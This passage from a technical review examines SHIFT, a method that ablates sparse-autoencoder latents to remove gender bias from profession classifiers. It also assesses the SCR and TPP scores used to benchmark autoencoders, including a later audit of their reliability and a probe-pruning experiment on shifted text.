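Marks and colleagues named their method SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. The ablation of CLIP's attention heads, described two sections ago, inspired it. To test it, they drew two sets of biographies from Bias in Bios:

- The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses.
- The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

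The classifier was trained on the ambiguous set and tested on the balanced one. Gender predicts the label perfectly in training, so the labels can't show whether the task is to recognise professions or genders. Group DRO wouldn't help, because the two groups that could separate gender from profession are missing from the training data. In the balanced set, gender predicts the correct label only half the time. Removing gender information should raise accuracy there if the rest of the text identifies the profession better than chance.

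The first classifier used Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues ran each biography through the model, averaged the activations in layer 4 over all the words, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They chose the layer by accuracy on held-out ambiguous data, without using the balanced set.

### From 67 latents to 12

SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's loss on the training data, and keep the latents with large effects.
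2. Read each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data, with those latents still at zero.

The first step needs a shortcut. Marks and colleagues had 16 SAEs up to layer 4, one for the embeddings (the vectors that represent words before the first layer) and three for each layer. With 32,768 latents in each SAE, that makes about half a million latents, far too many to switch off one at a time. Instead, they estimated the effects from gradients. Let $m=-\log C(y\mid x)$ be the loss, where $C(y\mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If a latent has activation $a(x)$, the simplest estimate of what happens when it goes to zero is

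$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}=\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a(x)}\big(0-a(x)\big).$$

This assumes that the loss changes in a straight line, which can be badly wrong when the classifier is confident. Suppose the loss is $\log(1+e^{-(1+4a)})$ and the latent's activation is 1. Zeroing the latent raises the loss by 0.31, but the formula predicts only 0.03, because the curve is almost flat at $a=1$. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over ten points between zero and the actual activation:

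$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha\in\{0,\,0.1,\dots,\,0.9\}}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\alpha a(x)}\big(0-a(x)\big).$$

In the example this gives 0.36, which is much closer. They added up each latent's effects over all the words in a biography, averaged the totals over biographies, and kept the 67 latents whose average effect was larger than 0.1 in either direction.

When they examined the 67 latents, they found that many simply detected gendered pronouns or names. One responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. In total they judged 55 latents irrelevant and kept 12.

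Human raters found these latents fairly easy to interpret. They scored interpretability from 0 to 100, giving an average of 81.5 to the 30 latents with the largest effects on this task, 52.8 to random latents and 36.0 to the 30 most influential neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers with an interest in AI safety, so other people might find the latents harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues had also planned to try SHIFT with neurons, but dropped the plan because they could interpret almost none of them.

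### Results on Pythia-70M

The table shows accuracy on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the same predictions match gender instead of profession, counting "professor" as "male" and "nurse" as "female".

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
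| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A good edit should bring gender accuracy down to 50%. In the balanced set, half of the professors and half of the nurses are women, so a classifier that always gets the profession right matches the person's gender half the time. The original classifier's score of 87.4% means it was mostly sorting people by gender.

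The two overall scores also reveal where the errors fall. Let $A$ be the average accuracy on male professors and female nurses, the groups in the training data, and $B$ the average accuracy on female professors and male nurses. With groups of equal size,

$$\text{profession}=\frac{A+B}{2},\qquad \text{gender}=\frac{A+(1-B)}{2}.$$

The original classifier had $A=99.3\%$ and $B=24.5\%$, so it misclassified about three-quarters of the people whose gender didn't fit the training pattern. SHIFT raised $B$ to 84.5% and lowered $A$ to 92.5%. With retraining, $B$ rose to 91.1% and $A$ recovered to 95.1%. This is what the theory predicts for a successful removal, with a large gain where gender had misled the classifier and a small loss where it had helped.

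As with the background in Waterbirds, gender may remain in the activations even when predictions no longer follow it, but retraining gives some further evidence that it was removed. Gender still predicts every label in the ambiguous set, so the new linear classifier would be expected to use any gender information that was easy to find. Instead, gender accuracy fell from 54.0% to 52.0% after retraining.

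The random control is weak because at most about 215 of the 32,768 latents in each SAE are active on a typical word, so most latents chosen at random are inactive on that word. The random control that Joseph and colleagues used on CLIP has the same weakness. A harder control would remove 55 latents chosen at random from the 67 that affect the classifier.

The concept bottleneck is a simpler method that also works without balanced labels. Marks and colleagues chose 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and measured how similar each biography's activations were to the model's vector for each word. They then trained a classifier on those 20 similarities alone. SHIFT clearly did better than the concept bottleneck on Pythia-70M, with or without retraining.

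### Did people choose better latents than the labels did?

A skyline is an upper reference point that uses information withheld from the method being tested. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues used the balanced set's gender labels to find the 55 latents in the circuit that most affected gender accuracy, then ablated them. This skyline matched SHIFT on profession accuracy and almost matched it on gender accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was 62.9%, against 76.0% for SHIFT.

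This could happen because the skyline ranks latents only by their effect on gender. It may remove a latent that responds to both female names and nursing terms, which a person might keep because it helps predict the profession. The ranking also doesn't take worst-group performance into account. Any two sets of 55 latents drawn from the same 67 share at least 43, so the whole gap must come from swapping at most 12 latents.

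However, the 62.9% doesn't fit the other two numbers in its row. If the groups are equal in size, a profession accuracy of 88.5% and a gender accuracy of 54.3% mean that female professors and male nurses average 84.2%. Even if one of those groups scored 100%, the other would score 68.4%, and the two remaining groups would score higher still. The group accuracies may come from a different sample of biographies than the overall accuracies, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Either way, the gap is weak evidence that human judgement beat the labels.

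The neuron skyline did much worse than either, although it also used the balanced labels. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons with the most influence on gender were also useful for recognising professions. This supports the view that SAE latents separate the two concepts better than neurons do. But 55 neurons may also be too few. In the same paper's experiments on grammar, about 100 latents explained most of the model's behaviour, but it took around 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

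### Gemma-2-2B depends more on retraining

The 2024 version of the paper covered only Pythia-70M. The version published at ICLR in 2025 keeps those results and adds Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Marks and colleagues found 46 influential latents in the Gemma model and judged 43 irrelevant.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
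| Random latents ablated | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Neuron skyline | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| Feature skyline | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Oracle | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The final result on Gemma is as good as on Pythia, but more of the improvement comes from retraining. Ablation raised profession accuracy by 8.3 points and retraining by another 19, whereas in the 2024 version Marks and colleagues credited ablation with most of the improvement. Without retraining, SHIFT's worst-group accuracy was far below the concept bottleneck's. That comparison is a little unfair, since the concept bottleneck trains its classifier after restricting the information, which SHIFT does only in the retraining step. With retraining, SHIFT leads by about six points. The feature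 skyline beat SHIFT on Gemma, so the advantage of human feature selection on Pythia didn't carry over.

Before retraining on Gemma, SHIFT left female professors and male nurses with an average accuracy of 74.5%. If the worst group scored 50.0%, it must be one of these two, and the other must have scored about 99%. The classifier seems to have stopped following gender but begun to lean heavily towards one profession.

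Zero-ablation can easily cause this. Suppose a classifier predicts "nurse" when $n+2f-1$ is positive, where $n$ is 0.5 for a nurse and −0.5 for a professor, and $f$ is a latent that is 1 for women and 0 for men.

| Biography | Original score | Score with $f=0$ | Score with $f=0$, constant retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Female professor | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
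| Male nurse | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Female nurse | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The original classifier mislabels female professors and male nurses. Setting the gender feature $f$ to zero removes the effect of gender, but it also makes every biography look like a man's, so the classifier predicts "professor" for everyone. The two professions still get different scores, and only the classifier's constant term is wrong. Retraining on male professors and female nurses therefore corrects it. Setting $f$ to its average of 0.5 would also have worked.

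The size of the original bias also depends on how the experimenters set up the classifier. Many layers of Gemma did equally well on the ambiguous data, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced set to pick layer 22, where the original classifier generalised worst. They say they did this to leave the most room for improvement, and that it was the only choice they made with that set. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turns SHIFT into an automated score for SAEs and reports a weaker bias in the same model. Its classifier for professors and nurses scored 86% on profession and 64% on gender before any edit. Gemma classifiers trained with large batches barely learned gender. SHIFT's large gain on Gemma is therefore measured against an unusually biased classifier.

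### SAEs trained for the subject

SHIFT can remove only what the SAE has learned to represent. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to address this limit with specialised SAEs, intended to have latents for concepts that are rare in general text but common in biographies. They used five example biographies to retrieve similar passages, totalling eight million tokens (word pieces), from Pythia's training data, and trained the existing SAEs further on those passages.

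They also tested a harder case, cutting each SAE to its first 4,096 latents, an eighth of the original number. The table gives the results on Pythia-70M, with scores after retraining in brackets.

| SAEs | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% (93.1%) | 54.0% (52.0%) | 76.0% (89.0%) |
| Specialised | 90.2% (93.4%) | 53.4% (51.9%) | 88.5% (89.5%) |
| Ordinary, cut to an eighth | 80.5% (80.0%) | 68.2% (68.8%) | 48.6% (57.1%) |
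| Specialised, cut to an eighth | 89.6% (93.2%) | 52.2% (52.1%) | 78.8% (88.5%) |

The main result, a rise in worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining, isn't a clean comparison of SAEs. Muhamed and colleagues chose the latents using the balanced set's gender labels, as in the feature skyline, rather than by reading them. They tried ablating between 1 and 200 latents and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data. The scores for ordinary SAEs match to the decimal those of Marks and colleagues, who had people choose the latents. Some of the 12.5-point gain could therefore come from the labels and the tuning.

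The worst-group score of 88.5% is also slightly too high to be consistent with the other scores in its row. The two overall scores imply an average of 86.8% on female professors and male nurses, and the worst group's score can't exceed that average. After retraining, the specialised SAEs lead by only half a percentage point.

The difference is clearer with the shortened SAEs. When the ordinary ones lost most of their latents, gender accuracy stayed near 68% and retraining didn't reduce it. Retraining, the last step of SHIFT, can repair a misplaced threshold but can't correct an incomplete removal, because using the remaining gender information still improves accuracy on the biased data. Further training on the retrieved passages restored almost all the lost performance. An SAE cut to the same size and trained further on general text would show how much of that recovery came from the choice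 of passages.

### Would deleting "she" have been enough?

The main objection to the experiment is that gender is too easy to remove from these biographies. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the edit on Pythia-70M with SAEs in different places:

| Where the edit ablates latents | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embeddings and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Embeddings only | 86% |
| Layers 0–4 only | 84% |
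| Layers 3–4 only | 81% |
| Layer 4 only, with one newer type of SAE | 90% |

The embeddings, the simplest part of the model, are the second-best single location. An embedding depends only on the word itself, so "her" has the same vector in every sentence. A latent there can do little more than detect particular words, so ablating it is similar to deleting those words from the text.

A later replication of SHIFT split the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues removed into the ten in the embeddings and the other 45. Ablating only the ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 88.5% and 76.0% from ablating all 55. Ablating only the 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Ablating either set alone achieved most of the full gain. This makes sense if later latents get much of their information about gender from the same few words, since removing it at either stage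 stops much of it from reaching the classifier.

If a handful of words carry most of the bias, an experimenter can delete them without using an SAE. The replication removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new linear classifier on the ambiguous set. The fair comparison is with SHIFT after retraining, since both methods train the classifier on data from which gender has been removed:

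| Method | Layer | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT with retraining | 4 | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted | 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Gendered words deleted | 4 | 86.5% | not given |

Word deletion matches SHIFT only when the classifier uses layer 1. At layer 4, SHIFT is more than six points better, possibly because the deeper layer picks up gender from the clues that remain, such as first names and words like "husband". SHIFT is therefore useful to anyone who has to use layer 4, or who couldn't tell without balanced labels that layer 1 would work better. But the task doesn't require layer 4, and deleting words takes far less work than training 16 SAEs and reading 67 latents.

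Another test from the replication suggests that the task hardly needs a language model. With a different model, a classifier trained only on the average embedding of each biography scored 92.7% after the gendered words were deleted. Averaging discards word order, so this classifier could use only which words occurred and how often. An oracle trained on the same kind of average, but with balanced data, scored 89%. A single run isn't enough to show that deletion works better than training on balanced data, but it does show that counting words is enough to tell professors from nurses.

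Bias in Bios is therefore too easy to show that SAEs are needed. An SAE whose latents only identified the current word could have passed the test. SHIFT did bring both models close to their oracles, but when two methods both come that close to the ceiling, the test can't show which would do better on a harder problem. The newer SAE in layer 4 also reached 90% without any embedding latents, so the method doesn't depend on editing individual words. To show an advantage over word deletion, an experiment would need a spurious feature that no short list of words captures.

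### Does SHIFT find biases that nobody expected?

Deleting gendered words requires someone to know that gender is the problem. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for cases where nobody knows what the unintended signal is and no data separate it from the intended one. The person inspecting the latents only needs to know the task. If the task is to recognise professions and a latent responds to "she", that person can reject the latent without having suspected a gender bias.

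This is a real difference between the two methods, but the experiment doesn't test it. Marks and colleagues both built the ambiguous set and judged the latents, so they knew about gender before they started reading. Adebayo and colleagues found that people often miss a planted signal when nobody has warned them about it, although their participants looked at attribution maps and concept scores for images. Gender would probably have been hard to miss here because so many of the 67 latents responded to pronouns and names. A reader might well miss a subtler signal spread over latents that each look vaguely relevant.

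People can also use one tool to find a bias and another to remove it. Someone who learned from the latents that the classifier relied on "she" and "her" could delete those words and retrain. Explanations that highlight words, like the ones crowd workers saw in the newsgroup experiment, might have revealed a bias this simple without an SAE.

Experimenters could test the claim directly by preparing several classifiers. Some would each have a different planted signal, and others would have none. The experimenters would give the latents to readers who knew the task but not the signals, then count how often the readers removed the right latents and how often they damaged a classifier with no planted signal.

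## Can spurious-feature removal be used to score sparse autoencoders?

Spurious-feature removal can distinguish a working sparse autoencoder (SAE) from a broken one, but it doesn't reliably rank working SAEs. In the previous section's experiment, Marks and colleagues ablated SAE latents to correct a classifier and judged the edit by the gain in accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues ran much the same experiment to grade the SAE. If ablating a few latents removes gender from a profession classifier and leaves everything else in place, the SAE probably represents gender in separate latents.

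Using spurious-feature removal to score sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). Researchers wanted such a score because nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. They usually measure how accurately an SAE rebuilds the activations and how few latents it uses on each input, but an SAE can do well on both without being useful. *SAEBench*, a suite of eight SAE measures that includes SCR, points out that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory rebuild every activation perfectly with one latent at a time and still explain nothing.

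### From a biased probe to a score

SCR works like this in *SAEBench*:

1. Train a linear classifier, the biased probe, on activations from one layer. The training texts are all biased in the same way, for example only male professors and female nurses.
2. Score each latent by its link to the spurious label, and take the top $N$.
3. Set those latents to zero, leaving the SAE's error term in place.
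4. Measure the probe's accuracy on balanced data, without retraining it.
5. Compare the gain with that of an oracle.

The attribution score in step 2 comes from a second probe, which predicts the spurious label. If $p$ holds that probe's weights, the score of a latent with direction $v_j$ and activation $f_j$ is

$$I_j=(v_j\cdot p)\,\big(\bar f_j^{\,+}-\bar f_j^{\,-}\big),$$

where $\bar f_j^{\,+}$ is the latent's average activation on texts with the spurious label (say, biographies of women) and $\bar f_j^{\,-}$ is its average on the others. The first factor is how far one unit of the latent moves the probe's output. The second is how much more active the latent is in one group. Suppose a latent for "she" has $v_j\cdot p=0.5$ and averages 3.0 on biographies of women and 0.2 on those of men. Its score is 1.4. A latent for full stops might move the probe more, at 0.9 per unit, but if it averages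 2.0 in both groups, its score is zero. SCR takes the latents with the largest scores in either direction.

The final score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the oracle's. Marks and colleagues' results on Pythia-70M can serve as an example, although they chose the latents by hand. Ablation raised accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the oracle reached 93.0%, so

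$$S=\frac{88.5-61.9}{93.0-61.9}=\frac{26.6}{31.1}\approx 0.86.$$

Their ablation of random latents, which left accuracy at 61.8%, would score about zero.

Dividing by the gap makes tasks comparable, but it magnifies noise when the gap is small. *SAEBench* tests each probe on 1,000 texts, so an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about one percentage point. That is 0.03 in the score when the gap is 31 points, and 0.10 when it is 10 points. Averaging over tasks reduces this noise. *SAEBench* uses eight tasks. In four, the labels are pairs of professions and the spurious label is gender. In the other four, they are pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews and the spurious label is the reviewer's sentiment.

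Which concept counts as spurious can depend on the model. Karvonen and colleagues found only weak gender bias in their Gemma-2-2B probes, so they swapped the roles and ablated profession latents to improve gender classification. On professors and nurses, the best SAE raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83%, while profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. The swap is reasonable in a test of whether an SAE separates two concepts. But it also shows how far SCR has moved from the original purpose, since nobody has to decide which concept is irrelevant to the task.

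Karvonen and colleagues also proposed Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which doesn't need a spurious correlation. They train one probe for each of several classes, such as dentist and architect, and ablate the latents most relevant to one class. The score is the fall in accuracy of that class's probe minus the average fall for the other probes. If the dentist probe loses 30 percentage points and the others lose four on average, TPP is 0.26.

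### Replacing the human reader

In SHIFT, the method that SCR automates, a person reads the latents and decides which ones are irrelevant. Karvonen and colleagues first gave this job to a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They selected the latents with the largest effect on the biased probe. For each one, they showed Claude five passages that activated it strongly and five words that it made more likely. Claude rated the latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. They then ablated the latents that Claude judged unrelated to the concept they wanted to keep.

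The judge often gave 0 to latents that were in fact related, so they counted any rating of 1 or more as a relation. Such errors matter because a profession latent with a false 0 for profession would be among those ablated. To check the judge, they labelled 60 examples themselves and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement were 50%, these values would mean agreement on 72% and 79% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues considered this good enough, but they had already revised the prompt after looking at cases where the judge disagreed with them. Agreement on fresh examples could be lower.

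SCR scores computed with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81 across SAEs, which suggests that the judge can be left out when comparing SAEs. The correlation isn't strong evidence that the judge interprets latents well, because both versions start from the same selected latents and the judge only removes some of them. A judge can also catch failures that the scores alone don't show. Without it, an untrained SAE scored relatively well on TPP, probably because about 9,000 of its latents were active at once.

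*SAEBench* dropped the judge to avoid its cost and possible biases. It chooses latents by their attribution scores, which come from a probe trained on the spurious label. Karvonen and colleagues note that this method corresponds to the feature skyline of Marks and colleagues, which used labels that SHIFT did not. SCR in this form therefore tests whether an SAE has separated a concept that someone has already named and labelled, rather than SHIFT's main claim that a person can remove a bias without having labels for it.

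### Which SAEs scored best?

*SAEBench* compares more than 200 SAEs of seven types, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Its headline results come from ablating 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect. On Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs had the best SCR scores in the usual range of sparsity. A Matryoshka SAE learns nested sets of latents, each trained to reconstruct the activation on its own. For example, the sets might be the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192, and all of them. This encourages the SAE to keep broad concepts in the smallest set and put details in the larger ones.

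Without this arrangement, a large SAE may split "female" into separate latents for pronouns, first names and family roles, so ablating 20 latents removes less of the concept. *SAEBench* suggests that this is why most types of SAE scored lower on SCR as they grew from 4,096 to about 65,000 latents, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. It reports that hierarchical SAEs led by 30–40% on measures such as SCR, although they were slightly worse at reconstructing activations. If SCR is valid, choosing SAEs by reconstruction alone would therefore favour the wrong ones.

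The advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M. *SAEBench* attributes this to the smaller model representing concepts such as professions more weakly. That is plausible, but the main result still comes from one model. The ranking of SAE types was stable when between 5 and 50 latents were ablated, but did not hold at 500.

SCR has since influenced the design of new SAEs. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) proposes combining several SAEs and cites better spurious correlation removal as part of the evidence that this is useful.

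### Does the same SAE get the same score twice?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the measures in the suite and concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. Chanin also co-wrote *SAEBench*.

The audit's simplest test scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE had about 65,000 latents and came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma models. With 10 latents ablated, SCR averaged 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008, which is 4.4% of the score. For other values of $N$, the variation was mostly between 3% and 6%. The most reliable measure in the suite, a larger set of probing tasks called sae-probes, varied by about 0.2%.

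To decide when a difference between two SAEs is larger than this noise, Chanin uses the threshold

$$|\Delta|^*=t\,s\sqrt2\approx 3.93\,s,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs and $t$ allows for having so few of them. Two SAEs scored once each would have to differ by about 0.03 when $N=10$ and by 0.09 when $N=500$. With 20 latents ablated, the average score was 0.263 and the threshold is again about 0.03. A lead of 30% would be about 0.08, so noise of this kind can't explain the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs.

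SCR is less reliable for detecting small improvements. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each, and scored them at several points in training. With $N=10$, differences between the variants accounted for only 9% of the variation in SCR. The rest came from the choice of seed and from fluctuations during training. A different variant scored highest with each seed, which illustrates the problem but adds little evidence, since it would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random. Researchers often compare variants as similar as these, and they would learn almost nothing from a single SCR result for each.

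### Scores that fall during training

An SAE's score on a good measure should usually improve during training. Chanin trained two Matryoshka SAEs and two BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each. BatchTopK is an ordinary type of SAE that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. The table shows the trend in SCR for three of the four SAEs, as the change in score per billion tokens after the first 100 million.

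| SAE (average latents active per token) | $N=10$ | $N=20$ | $N=50$ | $N=500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK (50) | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| BatchTopK (100) | −0.033 | −0.070 | −0.066 | −0.060 |
| Matryoshka (50) | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.066 |

A slope of −0.065 lowers the score by 0.09 over the remaining 1.4 billion tokens, which is a large drop for scores of this size. Meanwhile, reconstruction and accuracy on sae-probes kept improving.

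This seems to contradict Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SCR rose during training and took this as a sign that the metric worked. But they trained their SAEs for only 200 million tokens, and the SAEs reached about 85% of their final score within the first 20 million. Chanin's trends start later, so both results can be true. SCR may rise quickly while an SAE is learning basic features, then decline as training continues.

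Chanin treats the decline as a clear fault in the measure, which is too strong a conclusion if this is the only evidence. Training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and an SAE could get better at both while splitting gender across more latents. The fall in SCR would then correctly reflect that the SAE had become worse at isolating gender. At $N=10$ and $N=20$, the BatchTopK SAEs declined and the Matryoshka SAE in the table did not, which fits this explanation. Settling the question requires knowing how good the SAEs are without relying on SCR.

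### SAEs with a known right answer

Chanin therefore turned to synthetic activations from a generator with 16,384 known features. Each activation is a sum of a few feature directions with varying strengths. Many features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if a broader one is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, covering five types at seven levels of sparsity. The main measure of true quality was the average cosine similarity between each latent's direction and that of the known feature it was matched to.

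For the SCR test, one known feature stood in for profession and another for gender. Chanin trained the biased probe on examples that contained both features or neither, then ranked the SAEs by SCR and by true quality. He compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

With 10 latents ablated, the correlation was 0.65, so SCR was informative. With 50 it was −0.31, and with 500 it was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. The result for 500 may have little relevance in practice, because 500 latents made up 12% of these small SAEs but would be less than 1% of an SAE with 65,000. The result for 50 is more worrying, because 50 is within the range where *SAEBench* found stable rankings.

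Even with 10 latents, SCR did not rank a perfect SAE first. Chanin built this SAE by giving it the true directions and activations of the first 4,096 features, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher.

Chanin also repeated the test on three altered versions of the generator, where the correlations with 10 latents were 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10. Chanin argues that this spread is too wide to be sampling noise, but it is weak evidence that SCR depends on the generator. Each version had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, and a rank correlation over five items has a standard error of about 0.5 when there is no real relation.

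TPP did worse. With 10 latents ablated, its score had almost no correlation with true quality.

### Why might a perfect SAE score badly?

Chanin doesn't identify the cause, but recommends more datasets and more reliable probe training. Probe training clearly matters, since in one run of the synthetic test the correlation between SCR and true quality was 0.79 when the probe trained on batches of 16 examples and 0.54 with batches of 64.

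Another possible cause is that SCR sets latents to zero and doesn't retrain the probe. In the previous section's example, a classifier predicted "nurse" when $n+2f-1$ was positive, where $n$ was 0.5 for a nurse and −0.5 for a professor, and $f$ was 1 for women and 0 for men. Suppose one SAE represents all of $f$ with a single latent, and another splits it equally between two latents, only one of which is among the top $N$. The table shows the classifier's scores after each ablation.

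| Biography | Original | Half of gender removed | All of gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Female professor | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Male nurse | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Female nurse | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Accuracy** | **50%** | **75%** | **50%** |
| **SCR, if the oracle scores 100%** | **0** | **0.5** | **0** |

The SAE that isolates gender perfectly scores 0, and the one that splits it scores 0.5. As before, removing all of $f$ turns every prediction into "professor". Mean-ablation would avoid this and give the perfect SAE a score of 1.

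Chanin did not test this explanation, but the synthetic features, like $f$, are either absent or present with a positive strength. The effect may be weaker in real biographies, because an SAE can have latents for men as well as women, and ablating both kinds shifts the classifier less. But it can still be large. On Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues' ablation would score only 0.30, but retraining the last layer after the same ablation matched the oracle, for a score of 1. Retraining the probe might therefore make SCR fairer, but it would add another step that can vary between runs.

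A reply to the audit from the other *SAEBench* developers, or a revised version of SCR, is hard to find.

### A poor ranking doesn't mean a failed edit

The audit is evidence about comparing SAEs and doesn't show that ablating latents fails to correct a given classifier. Someone with a biased classifier and balanced test data can measure the effect of an edit directly. If accuracy rises, the edit has improved that classifier, whether or not the SAE would rank highly on synthetic data. But if one SAE's edit gains slightly more accuracy than another's, it doesn't follow that the first SAE represents features better in general.

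In one check, Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma Scope SAE's latents, so that each latent kept its activations but had the wrong direction. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, and it was also about zero for a random SAE with the same sparsity. The gains from ablation therefore depend on the SAE having learned something real about the model, even if small differences in the gain don't show which SAE learned more.

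A low SCR score is also weak evidence against using an SAE for a particular edit, because retraining may recover the lost accuracy, as the Gemma result shows.

Anyone who tries several SAEs on one classifier and keeps the best one faces the same selection problem described for DomainBed. For example, Karvonen and colleagues report that ablation raised profession accuracy on Pythia-70M from 72% to 91% for professors and nurses. The 91% is the best result from any of their SAEs, so some of that gain may come from choosing the SAE after seeing the test results.

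## Do feature edits help on natural shifts and beat simpler methods?

There is little evidence that interpretable feature edits help on natural shifts or beat simpler methods there. Most relevant experiments since 2025 compare a classifier built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with an ordinary linear classifier on new data, and the ordinary one usually does better. One of these experiments also removed latents that a language model had labelled irrelevant, but the gains were small and inconsistent.

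### Pruning latents on shifted text

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The baseline was logistic regression on the activations at the last token. For the SAE probe, they picked the $k$ latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then ran logistic regression on those latents alone.

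They tested both probes on shifted data for eight of the tasks, with 300 examples per task. Two tasks, on grammar and entailment, already had a harder test set from other researchers. They changed the language of the text for three tasks on recognising a phrase. For the other three, about historical figures, they altered the names or used cartoon characters instead. Most of these shifts are constructed, but unlike the shift in Spawrious, they don't reverse a known correlation.

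The score is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on the classifier's threshold. In the earlier example, zeroing a gender latent turned every prediction into "professor" and left accuracy at 50%, but AUC rose from 0.75 to 1 because both nurses now scored higher than both professors.

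The SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues considered two possible reasons: the probes might use spurious latents, or they might use relevant latents that don't work on the new data. To test the first, they took three tasks on which the SAE probe had done badly and pruned its latents:

1. Take the eight latents that differ most between the classes.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe each one.
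3. Have OpenAI's o1 model rank the descriptions by relevance to the task, with an instruction to put latents lower if they looked spurious given the shift.
4. Train a probe on the top $k$ latents, for each $k$ from 1 to 8.

Pruning from eight latents to one raised AUC on the shifted data by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on the entailment task. The result for the third task, recognising politicians, is unclear. The main text reports that AUC "increases" by 0.077 after pruning, yet concludes that the task needs all eight latents, which would make sense only if AUC had fallen. The appendix describes pruning as a failure on this task, and its graph caption says that two datasets improve and one does not. "Increases" is therefore probably a slip for "decreases", in which case the three changes average almost zero.

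The smaller gain is also within sampling error: an AUC near 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.03 if half of the 300 examples are positive. Kantamneni and colleagues don't report the effect of pruning seven of the eight latents at random, so even the larger gain could come from using fewer latents, regardless of which are kept.

They conclude that spurious latents are not the main reason the probes fail, because pruning recovers only a small part of the performance lost to the shift. Their results for the "living room" task show why. The table gives each latent's individual AUC, in the order o1 ranked them.

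| Rank | Description (shortened) | AUC on English text | AUC on French text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
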